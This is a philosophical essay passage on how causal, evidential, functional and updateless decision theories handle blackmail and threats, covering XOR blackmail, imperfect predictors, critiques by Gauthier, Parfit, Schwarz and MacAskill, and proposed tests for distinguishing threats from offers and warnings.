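EDT also allows one agent's choice to bear on another's prediction without causing it, so FDT might seem to be EDT under a new name. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a case called XOR blackmail to separate them. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other, but not both.") A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

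- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The homeowner knows all this from the letter. If she follows EDT, she reasons that, given the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and refusing would mean she does. Losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and her willingness to pay only makes her a source of income for the predictor.

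An agent following FDT considers what depends on the output of its decision procedure, which includes the predictor's decision to send the letter but not the presence of termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, Levinstein and Soares value paying at −$1,001,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*) and refusing at −$1,000,000 × *t*, so paying is $1,000 worse. These sums include the $1,000 payment even in cases where no letter would come. Without the payment in those cases, a policy of paying is worse by $1,000 × (1 − *t*), and the agent still refuses unless termites are certain. An agent following CDT also refuses, because paying would not cause the termites to vanish.

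Soares and Fallenstein's version uses larger sums, which show how much this mistake could cost. An artificial agent puts the chance of a company scandal at 0.4 percent. A scandal would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. If the agent would refuse, it loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. If it would pay, it also loses $100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal, which brings its average loss to $100.2 million.

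An agent that reasons as in EDT but chooses its policy before any letter arrives also avoids the mistake, because at that point a policy of paying is not evidence about whether the house has termites. This is why UDT can treat an agent's output as evidence and still refuse in this case.

XOR blackmail shows which correlations FDT takes into account, but it is not a threat in the sense used here, because the sender neither causes the harm nor could prevent it. The agent's policy determines only whether the agent hears about the harm, whereas in mechanical blackmail it helps determine whether the harm happens.

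### The letter game with an imperfect predictor

Real threateners may mistakenly pass over a target that would have paid, or threaten one that refuses. Suppose the threatener in the letter game predicts the target's policy correctly with probability *a*, whichever policy the target has. If it expects payment, it binds itself and writes the letter. Otherwise it does nothing.

A target whose policy is to pay receives a letter when the threatener is right, which happens with probability *a*. The letter costs it 60, so its average loss is 60*a*. A target whose policy is to refuse receives a letter only when the threatener is wrong, with probability 1 − *a*. It then suffers the harm of 100, for an average loss of 100(1 − *a*). Refusing is the better policy if

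100(1 − *a*) < 60*a*, which means that *a* > 100/160 = 0.625.

When the threatener predicts with an accuracy of 0.9, a policy of paying loses 54 on average and a policy of refusing loses 10. At 0.5, the threatener is only guessing, and paying loses 30 on average while refusing loses 50. An agent following UDT or FDT would therefore refuse in the first case and pay in the second. It refuses when its policy has enough influence on whether the threat is made, not because either theory contains a rule against giving in to threats.

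More generally, refusing is better when the accuracy *a* is above *H*/(*H* + *D*), where *H* is the harm and *D* the demand. For the virus, with a harm of $150 million and a demand of $100 million, the required accuracy is 0.6. If the harm in the letter game rises to 10,000 while the demand stays at 60, the required accuracy is about 0.994. High stakes weaken this reason for refusing, as they weakened reputation and anger, but refusing is still better for any finite harm if the predictor is accurate enough.

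A threatener can also profit by asking for less. If its accuracy is 0.7, a target that refuses loses 30 on average. The target does better with a policy of paying any demand below about 43, because paying 43 with probability 0.7 also loses about 30 on average. At an accuracy of 0.99, the limit falls to about 1. An imperfect predictor can therefore extract something from an agent following FDT, but the amount shrinks as its predictions improve, so the threatener would gain if its targets could not rely on its judgment.

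The threshold also depends on the kind of mistake the threatener makes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer never overlooks a victim who would pay. If the threatener in the letter game likewise wrote to every target that would pay, those targets would always lose 60. Refusing would then be better as long as the threatener wrongly wrote to fewer than 60 percent of the targets that would refuse.

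Refusal may also do better than in these sums, because a threatener that knows its own accuracy will consider how common refusal is. Suppose its accuracy is 0.7 and only 10 of 100 targets would pay. It would predict payment from 7 of those 10 and, wrongly, from 27 of the 90 that would refuse. If it wrote to all 34, it would gain 7 × 60 = 420 and lose 27 × 20 = 540, so it would do better to write to nobody.

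### When refusing stops working

The threshold of 0.625 holds only if the threatener's prediction depends on how the target decides, and a good record of predictions is not enough to show that it does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent following FDT also takes both boxes, since a different decision would not have changed the prediction. Similarly, a threatener might write to every shop in a town because it knows that nine shopkeepers in ten pay. It would be right 90 percent of the time, but a shopkeeper who decided to refuse would still get the letter. If paying means a loss of 60 and refusing a loss of 100, a shopkeeper following either UDT or FDT would pay.

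Refusing also works only if the threatener acts on its prediction. If it has bound itself to threaten everyone, regardless of what it expects them to do, a policy of refusing brings the harm every time. The same is true if the threatener gains from punishing. If carrying out the threat were worth +5 to it instead of −20, it would threaten even targets it expected to refuse. Refusing would then not prevent threats, so an agent following FDT would pay 60 to avoid losing 100.

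In these cases, the threatener predicts the target's policy and responds to it. If the roles are reversed, the target's ability to predict can become a weakness. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which a human and an agent following a version of UDT each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand UDT in detail but has heard that the agent predicts people very well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the most it can still get. The human, though less capable, gets more because the agent adapts to the human's choice. A threatener could likewise try committing itself without looking at the target's policy, leaving the target to predict the commitment.

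### The missing theory of counterfactuals

The calculations above all assume that the target knows what would have happened if its procedure had given a different output. But a procedure's output on a particular input is a matter of logic, so asking what would follow from a different output is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. FDT avoids this difficulty by taking the graph *G* as given. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares called how to work out such a graph from observation and experiment perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also acknowledges that FDT needs a fuller account of these counterfactuals, and of when two procedures are similar enough for one to depend on the other's output. UDT has the same problem with the function M, which must give the probability of each history under policies that the agent will not adopt.

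Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways to fill the gap. The first is a graph that includes algorithms as well as causes. But an agent using such a graph would have to recognize its own algorithm in the physical world, even if a predictor had written it in another programming language or disguised it. The agent would also need to know how its output affects algorithms that only resemble its own, such as a blackmailer's rough model of it.

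The second way uses mathematical proof. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome looks for a policy that provably leads to it. In a simplified version of retro blackmail, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150 (in millions of dollars). The agent first looks for a policy that leads to 0. It finds no proof that paying does, because the researcher attacks if the agent would pay. It finds a proof that refusing does, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too, so it refuses. The agent doesn't have to locate the copy in advance, because it does so in finding the proof.

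This method fails in some simple cases. Suppose a program always returns "Low," which yields 1, when it could have returned "Medium" for 2 or "High" for 3. We can prove that the program does not return "Medium." In standard logic, anything follows from a false statement, so we can also prove that if the program returned "Medium," it would get 3. The method may then name "Medium" as the best choice. An agent that uses the method to evaluate itself avoids this error, provided that arithmetic is consistent, because it would adopt any policy it had proved it would not adopt. But the method still requires a computer that can tell whether a proof exists, and no such computer is possible. The method also has difficulty when outcomes depend on chance, as they do with a threatener that is right 70 percent of the time.

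Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from unproven conjectures, some of which must be false, and people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. If a target knows that a threatener has read its source code, it can be fairly confident that its policy affects the threatener's prediction. If the threatener has only met the target once, or has dealt with others like it, the target has to guess what *a* is, and the theory gives it no method for guessing.

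## Whether it is rational to refuse after the threat has been made

A target that follows UDT or FDT refuses to pay even with the letter in its hand. The argument that this is rational runs as follows:

1. If the threatener predicts well enough, a policy of refusing has better expected results than a policy of paying.
2. A rational agent does whatever its best policy prescribes for the situation it is in.
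3. The letter has arrived, and the best policy prescribes refusing.
4. So a rational target refuses, although paying would now leave it 40 better off.

Few critics deny that refusing can be the better policy. They object to inferring that the target should still refuse once the letter has arrived. The policy does well because it usually keeps the letter from being sent. After it arrives, refusing loses the target 100 and giving in loses it 60, and the critics see no reason to accept the larger loss for the sake of cases that the target now knows did not happen.

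Philosophers were arguing about this step long before anyone proposed FDT, mostly in connection with promises and nuclear deterrence.

### Resolute choice

The dispute belongs to the study of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve an agent badly even though each one looks right when the agent makes it. The philosopher Edward McClennen contrasted two ways of planning for this problem. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and considers only plans that it would then carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and later sticks to it because it is the plan, even if another option looks better by then.

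In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a 1990 book chapter, McClennen argues that sophisticated choosers waste money. They will pay someone a modest fee for a service even when they would be better off doing it themselves however events turned out. In the letter game, the service might be a guard who charges 5 to ensure that the target cannot pay a threatener. A sophisticated target hires the guard because it expects to give in otherwise, while a resolute target refuses without help and keeps the 5, provided that the threatener can tell how resolute it is.

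This is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it does not show that refusing is better than paying once the letter has come, since a sophisticated target would also want to get rid of its guard at that point.

In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), the philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to a different argument by McClennen, about games in which each player assumes that the other will foresee what it concludes. McClennen thought this assumption would lead each player to act as if it moved first and the other then responded. Two drivers in Chicken who reasoned that way would both go straight and crash. Gibbard agreed that such reasoning is foolish but denied that the assumption leads to it. He thought McClennen had confused two kinds of "if."

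Gibbard imagines that he has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. He is reliable at arithmetic, so he can accept that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But it would be absurd to mark $130 for that reason. He should decide based on what would happen if he were to mark it, and he would get nothing, because the total is $125.

A target holding the letter could make a similar mistake. If the target is going to refuse, it may be true that the threatener has probably foreseen this. A causal decision theorist will call this irrelevant, because if the target were to refuse now, the letter would still be there and the harm would follow. Defenders of FDT agree that a choice should depend on what would happen, but they hold that if the target's procedure were to return "refuse," the threatener would have predicted this and not written.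 In Gibbard's games, each player predicts the other by working out what it would be rational to do, so a player who did something else would surprise the other, but a threatener that runs the target's own code is much harder to surprise.

### Constrained maximization and rational irrationality

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is rational. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because this brings the highest utility one can get in dealing with them. He then argues that once an agent has this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called such an agent a constrained maximizer.

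Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The one who harvests first is about to retire to Florida, so after getting help he will have nothing to gain by returning it. If his neighbour can see this, she won't help, and both will do worse than they could have. To give her a sincere assurance, he has to believe he will have good reason to keep it. Gauthier argues that he will, because giving the assurance and keeping it together make up the best course of action he can choose.

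Gauthier reaches the same verdict on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar who is good at reading intentions will give someone $1 million at midnight if that person intends, at that moment, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm, and the money doesn't depend on actually drinking it. Gauthier thinks a rational person would form the intention and then drink.

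The farmer and the toxin drinker have gained more from their commitments than they lose by honouring them. A commitment to punish is different, because the threatener has to honour it only if the threat has failed. Gauthier had defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence, but he withdrew that defence in 1994. He argued that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, since it leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. Doing so can still be rational as part of a wider policy of making threats, if that policy has left the threatener better off overall.

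Under Gauthier's test, whether a target should refuse depends on how many threats its policy of refusing has already deterred. If the policy has deterred none and the target refuses the one letter that comes, it ends up with −100. Without the policy it would have paid and ended up with −60, so the test favours paying. But if the policy has already deterred two other letters, the target would have paid three times without it and lost 180. It can refuse the one letter that comes and still be 80 better off for having had the policy, so the test favours refusing. FDT recommends refusing even if the policy has deterred no other letters.

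Derek Parfit did not think a disposition's past benefits could make it rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to enslave the other, who becomes a "threat-ignorer" to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The disposition to ignore threats has saved the threat-ignorer's life before, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If the benefits of a disposition make it rational to act on it, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. Parfit asks why anyone should do this "merely because this disposition once saved my life."

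Parfit thought it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. One example is the father who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. Gauthier had objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require the acts, because the disposition to refuse deters threateners, and a refusal after deterrence has failed is only an unwelcome side effect.

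A defender of FDT can reply that the disposition to refuse is hard to separate from the act of refusing when the threatener predicts by running the target's reasoning, because a target that would pay on seeing the letter does not have that disposition. Parfit could accept this and still call the refusal irrational, since he argues that being unable to overcome a disposition does not make it rational to act on it.

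### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published objections he had first made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines someone who would be ruined if their indiscretion became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain never to face anything like this again.

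Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane." Blackmailers may mostly leave refusers alone, but he doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who has already been approached and can no longer avoid the blackmail.

Whether FDT advises refusal depends on the size of the demand, the harm threatened and the blackmailer's accuracy. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and the demand is for $1, refusal is the better policy only if the blackmailer's accuracy is above 1,000,000/1,000,001, which means that a person who refuses has less than about one chance in a million of receiving the demand. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, an agent following FDT pays the dollar. Someone who refuses may still receive the demand, though, and Schwarz's objection is that refusing is insane for that person.

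A commenter on Schwarz's essay defended FDT by appealing to this rarity. The commenter argued that a victim who refuses can't be in the situation if the blackmailer is infallible, and that if the blackmailer is fallible, the situations in which paying does better are less likely than those in which refusing does better. Schwarz agreed that refusing does better on average but did not accept that this determines what this victim should do.

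Another defence of refusing is that the victim may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would prevent the real demand. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defence is more convincing if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of the victim than if the blackmailer only reads a file on the victim's past behaviour, because reading a file creates no simulated victim who could be making the choice.

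Schwarz also thinks an agent can get the benefits of refusing without FDT. A victim with enough pride would rather face ruin than give in, so it refuses while following CDT, and blackmailers learn to avoid such victims. Pride, like anger, works by changing what the victim wants. This leaves open what a victim without such pride should do.

### The Bomb case

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, described a case in which the agent could lose much more. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the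 last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that someone has predicted.

CDT and EDT recommend taking Right, while FDT recommends taking Left. A policy of taking Right costs $100 for certain, and a policy of taking Left carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of death, so Left is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. But the agent can already see the bomb in Left, so it knows it will die if it takes Left.

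MacAskill uses the case to support a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the payoff of every act should choose the act with the highest payoff. A target holding a letter from a committed threatener is in the same position, so by this principle it should pay. But the principle contradicts the claim that a rational agent acts on its best policy, so MacAskill has to rely on the case itself to persuade anyone who accepts that claim.

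Guaranteed Payoffs also has an awkward consequence. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him $1,000 in town. Once in town, the traveller is certain that he would lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing, so the principle forbids it. Travellers who follow the principle therefore die in the desert if the driver predicts well. Gauthier's test gives more intuitive results in both this case and the bomb case. The traveller should pay, because being someone who pays saved his life, and the agent facing the bomb should take Right, because the agent gained nothing by being someone who takes Left. Under FDT, the traveller should pay, but the agent should take Left.

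Abram Demski, who has worked on theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that a decision problem has to include "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario." Almost all agents who would take Left find no bomb there and keep their $100, and a description that starts with the bomb leaves them out. On this view, the agent who burns resembles a gambler who accepted a bet at excellent odds and lost. The comparison is imperfect because the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas a gambler can't take back a losing bet.

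MacAskill had objected to judging choices by their expected utility before the agent learned anything. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argued that, judged by the earlier beliefs, the person should still choose avocado. Demski pointed out that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Even by the earlier beliefs, "choose whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "always choose avocado". An agent following UDT therefore uses its observations in ordinary decisions. It differs from other agents only where its response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it would have observed something else.

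Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the prediction did not depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, and UDT also recommends taking Right. The disagreement arises only if the predictor simulated how the agent responds to a bomb. In the letter game, the threatener has to predict the response to a letter, so this reply does not help a target that wants to avoid the conflict.

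*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defence on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether they do. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If users of the second read its minus sign as a plus, the two seem to run the same algorithm. If they read it in the usual way, the algorithms seem to differ. Whether a threatener is running a target's reasoning might likewise depend on how someone interprets the threatener's symbols.

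A defender of FDT can reply that both calculators' displays depend on the same sum, whatever anyone takes the minus sign to mean, and that FDT requires only this dependence. This resolves the calculator example, but the target of a threat still has no general rule for deciding which threateners' predictions depend on its decision in the right way.

### Refusal as a commitment

MacAskill suspects that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, because it seems to concern what kind of agent to be rather than which act is right. Some people therefore propose resolving the deadlock by reading FDT as a theory of which commitments to make, leaving open whether it is rational to keep them when the time comes.

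Both sides agree that a target should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before threateners predict its behaviour. It doesn't have to foresee each threat, because it could commit once to doing whatever it would have been best to have committed to. It would then act much like an agent following FDT. Someone who takes the box with the bomb would be keeping a commitment even though it means burning to death. That is at least easier to understand than the claim that burning to death is the best choice available.

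MacAskill's own alternative, Global CDT, has a similar result. It judges acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by their causal effects, so a disposition to refuse blackmail can be the right one to have even though refusing is the wrong act. This is close to Parfit's position.

When the economist's target deposits money with a third party, it is already committing itself on causal grounds. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues more generally that an agent following CDT can commit to any policy that will cause others to treat it better. But the agent needs some way to commit. A computer program may be able to rewrite itself, but a person may have nothing stronger than a resolution, and the toxin puzzle shows how hard it is to resolve to do something one expects to have every reason not to do.

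A CDT agent would also make a narrower commitment than FDT recommends. As in retro blackmail, it would see no point in committing to refuse a threatener that already had a copy of its code, since the commitment can't affect the copy.

The commitment reading also leaves out agents who never committed to anything. A target may have just come into existence when its first letter arrives, or it may never have thought about threats. If the threatener predicted its response from a copy of its reasoning, FDT recommends refusing. A target following CDT has no commitment to keep, so it pays. A commitment it would have made, but didn't, has no effects, so the target would need some other reason to act on it. The only reason offered is that a rational agent acts on its best policy, which is the claim in dispute.

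This disagreement could matter in practice, because a threatener has reason to find its targets before they commit to refusing. If the threatener can predict that a target will refuse even without an earlier commitment, that target is protected, while one that follows CDT is not.

DiGiovanni doubts that people often face problems of this kind. Soares argued that they are everywhere, since people constantly reveal how they make decisions. One of his examples is a job candidate whose boldness shows in their manner and wins over the interviewer. DiGiovanni answers that resolving to be bold causes the confident manner, so CDT recommends the resolution too. Someone who is already behaving shyly can't undo the impression by deciding to act boldly at the last moment.

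### Whether agents who refuse do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality left its followers worse off, and they add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT.

Schwarz replies that the answer depends on which targets are counted. Among targets that have received a letter, those that pay lose 60 and those that refuse lose 100. Among all the targets a threatener might consider, those that refuse can lose much less. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But he prefers to compare theories by how their followers fare across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this test is better.

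Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse over a whole life. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends that he have them. A man in his position who follows CDT does not have children and has a better life. A commenter objected that the father must have had the same reason to have children, and the grandfather before him, so the story needs an endless line of ancestors. The commenter added that if the link between father and son is only probable, following FDT still raises the chance of existing. Schwarz saw no meaningful sense in which followers of FDT do better.

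How well a decision theory serves an agent also depends on the environment. MacAskill points out that nobody would want a daughter to follow FDT in a world that burned its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma, not on which theory it holds. Schwarz answers that causal decision theorists won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. For UDT, success can be defined clearly. Demski explains that UDT does best when policies are judged by their expected utility under the agent's prior. DiGiovanni notes that success in this sense follows trivially from the definition.

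Even if agents who refuse threats clearly do better than those who give in, Parfit would deny that this settles whether refusing is rational. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only those called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would be useful but false. Threateners differ from the demon in that they respond to what a target will do, not to what it believes about rationality. Success against them is therefore a fairer test of rationality than the demon's rewards, but Parfit's distinction still applies, because a disposition to refuse can be useful without making the act of refusing rational.

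The argument also has an empirical version, which is that agents that refuse will prosper and spread whether or not philosophers call them rational. DiGiovanni, who favours taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, has reluctantly come to think that this version fails too, because how well an agent does in bargaining depends on whom it meets. Suppose that in the letter game some threateners predict perfectly and leave refusers alone, while the rest write to everyone and punish every refusal. If the second group makes up a share *q* of all threateners, refusing loses 100*q* on average and paying loses 60, so refusers do better only when *q* is below 0.6.

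Where refusing is beneficial, agents following CDT can commit to it and do just as well. A reader asked whether this would amount to selection in favour of theories like FDT. DiGiovanni replied that selection favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them well, but not agents who act as they would have committed to act even though they had no chance to influence anyone. For example, an agent that had no opportunity to commit before a single counterfactual mugging, and hands over $100 after losing the coin toss, ends up $100 poorer and gains nothing.

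Some training methods for artificial agents also appear to favour choices like those of CDT. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward to expect from each act. Under certain assumptions, such an agent can settle only on a policy that still looks best when the agent expects to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take both boxes.

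## Telling threats apart from offers, warnings and deterrence

Everyone in that dispute assumes that the target can recognize a threat, but an agent that refuses threats has to decide which demands count as threats. If its policy covers too many demands, the agent loses trades. For example, a buyer who values an object at £1,000 would lose a gain of £500 by refusing a firm price of £500 as extortion. If the policy covers too few, threateners can get around it by rephrasing their demands. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), an essay on LessWrong, imagines an extortionist who reports that somebody else is planning to hurt the target, and who offers to prevent this if the target covers the expense.

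A simple rule for identifying threats is useful because most agents can't work out the results of every policy. An agent that could would need no definition of a threat, since it would refuse wherever refusing did better. A simple rule also helps others tell in advance what the agent will refuse, and refusal deters only those who can tell.

Defining a threat as a commitment to harm that also costs the threatener, and that serves only to change the target's choice, runs several ideas together. People have proposed at least four separate tests:

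- The baseline test: by refusing, the target ends up worse off than in some specified normal course of events.
- The cost test: once the target has refused, the agent would do better not to carry out the harm.
- The purpose test: the agent chooses the harm because the target dislikes it, and would not choose it if the target didn't mind.
- The response test: the agent would not have committed itself to the harm if it had expected the target to behave the same way regardless.

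Six cases show where the tests give different results: a landlord who will evict a tenant for not paying the rent, a tax authority that imprisons people who refuse to pay, a seller who turns down a low price, a boulder rolling towards a traveller, an agent that has altered itself to behave like a boulder, and a bank that vows to destroy its own money if anyone robs it.

### Worse than what?

Most philosophical work on the baseline test follows Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). Threats and offers both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life." A proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than the baseline. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat.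 People who turn down a holiday salesman get no holiday, but they wouldn't normally get a free one, so the salesman is making an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events." This could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, then one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the target prefers. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

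Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the other baselines disagree. But if those preferences always matter, almost any condition becomes a threat. A worker would like to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer who fires idle workers would be threatening them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepted one such consequence, that if Jones can't bear Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

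Other philosophers have proposed different baselines. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the normal course of events as the baseline: a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman compares the proposal with what the target could get if the proposer were not interfering, so an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island is making an ordinary offer unless the employer also stops people from building boats to leave. Alan Wertheimer asks whether refusing would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate the target's rights.

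The landlord and the seller make no threat under either of Nozick's baselines. Tenants who don't pay usually lose their homes, and few people think they have a right to stay without paying. The bank's vow is a threat if robbers usually get away with the money, but not if the baseline is what they are entitled to. To apply a moral baseline to the tax authority, we must first decide whether the person owes the tax.

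In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong (2013) shows how easily the baseline can shift. "Pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" sounds like an offer, while "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop" sounds like extortion. Armstrong argues that the consequences of paying and not paying could be the same in both cases, and that only the assumed baseline differs. One commenter answered that the baseline is a fact about how things stood before the negotiation. Nesov replied that a landslide might already have been heading for the target's house at that time. If the baseline includes the landslide, it is unclear why it doesn't also include a determined blackmailer's plans.

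A moral baseline is also suited to a different question from the one a target faces. Philosophers of coercion mostly want to know when pressure excuses a wrongful act or makes consent invalid, and rights plausibly matter there. The target wants to know whether refusing will deter demands. That depends on what the other agent predicts and wants, and an agent can be easy to deter from something it has a right to do.

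### Tests that look at the threatener

The cost test needs no baseline because it depends only on what the threatener would prefer after a refusal. Armstrong similarly defines a threat as a commitment by one agent to do X unless another does Y. X must be against the first agent's own interest, and that agent would not do X if it knew Y would never happen. The second agent must also prefer that the first had not made the commitment. One example is a lover who demands money from the other and vows, if refused, to publish letters that would embarrass them both.

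Suppose an owner values an object at £9 and vows to reject any offer of £10 or less. Turning down £10 would cost him £1, and he would do it only to get more, so a test that identifies threats by what they would cost the threatener to carry out counts his vow as a threat. Armstrong found no formal difference between this case and selling back love letters, even though driving a hard bargain over an object seems reasonable and selling back the letters doesn't. The cost test also misses some obvious threats. A kidnapper who would rather kill a hostage than release a witness loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

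Whether the landlord's eviction notice is a threat depends on the housing market. If another tenant is waiting, eviction pays for itself and the notice is not a threat. The same notice becomes a threat if the flat would stand empty, because the landlord would then bear the legal costs and gain nothing from evicting.

The purpose test separates harm that is a side effect from harm that is used as a tool. A company that builds a road through someone's house because that is the shortest route would build it there even if the owner were glad to see the house go. A company that diverts the road towards the house to make the owner pay would have no reason to divert it if the owner were glad. By this test, the landlord makes no threat, since he wants the rent and would evict a non-paying tenant even if the tenant were happy to leave. The tax authority does make a threat, because it uses prison to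 make people pay, which would not work if they enjoyed being there.

But ordinary businesses sometimes use discomfort to influence customers too. A commenter on Nesov's essay mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. The purpose test also covers harm done purely out of spite, which refusal can't prevent.

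The response test comes closest to what a target needs to know. Yudkowsky suggested a version of it in reply to Armstrong, arguing that a blackmailer who would lose by publishing the letters would not bother making the threat if the victim ignored such threats. Refusing achieves nothing if the agent would do the harm whatever the target's policy was. The test also makes the meaning of "warning" clear. A customer who has found a cheaper supplier and will leave unless the old one matches the price is giving a warning, while one who would stay in any case but vows to leave in order to get a discount is making a threat.

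The landlord with a queue of tenants is therefore only giving a warning. What the tax authority says is only partly a warning. It would take money from a defaulter's bank account even if penalties never changed anyone's behaviour, because it gets the money. Imprisonment brings in no tax, so the authority would have little reason to imprison people who could not be influenced.

The seller is still a problem for this test, which counts his commitment to a higher price as a threat too. He commits only because he expects the buyer to respond, and he would have accepted £10 if he had expected the buyer to offer no more. Yudkowsky treated such cases as a separate problem about how to divide the gains from trade, but allowed that a finished theory might show the two problems to be the same.

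### Boulders and their imitators

A traveller who steps out of the way of a rolling boulder is not giving in to anything. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* notes that almost all theorists think coercion has to come from people, not circumstances. The other tests give the same result, since a boulder has no interests, purposes or expectations.

Suppose an agent wants the road to itself, so it modifies itself to keep going no matter who is in the way. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* how an artificial agent could gain from this kind of change. If its threats are not credible, it could visibly alter its utility function so that it would suffer from breaking its word. It would expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function. But it would then prefer to carry out a threat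 that the target had defied, so the threat would no longer meet the cost test.

The tests detect this agent's threat only if they are applied to the moment when it altered itself. By its original preferences, a collision would have been bad, and it would not have made the change if it had expected everyone to stand still. A commenter on Nesov's essay makes the same point about cruelty. If people refuse only threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out, others have a reason to start enjoying harm. The target should therefore ask whether they would have started enjoying it if they hadn't expected the target to respond.

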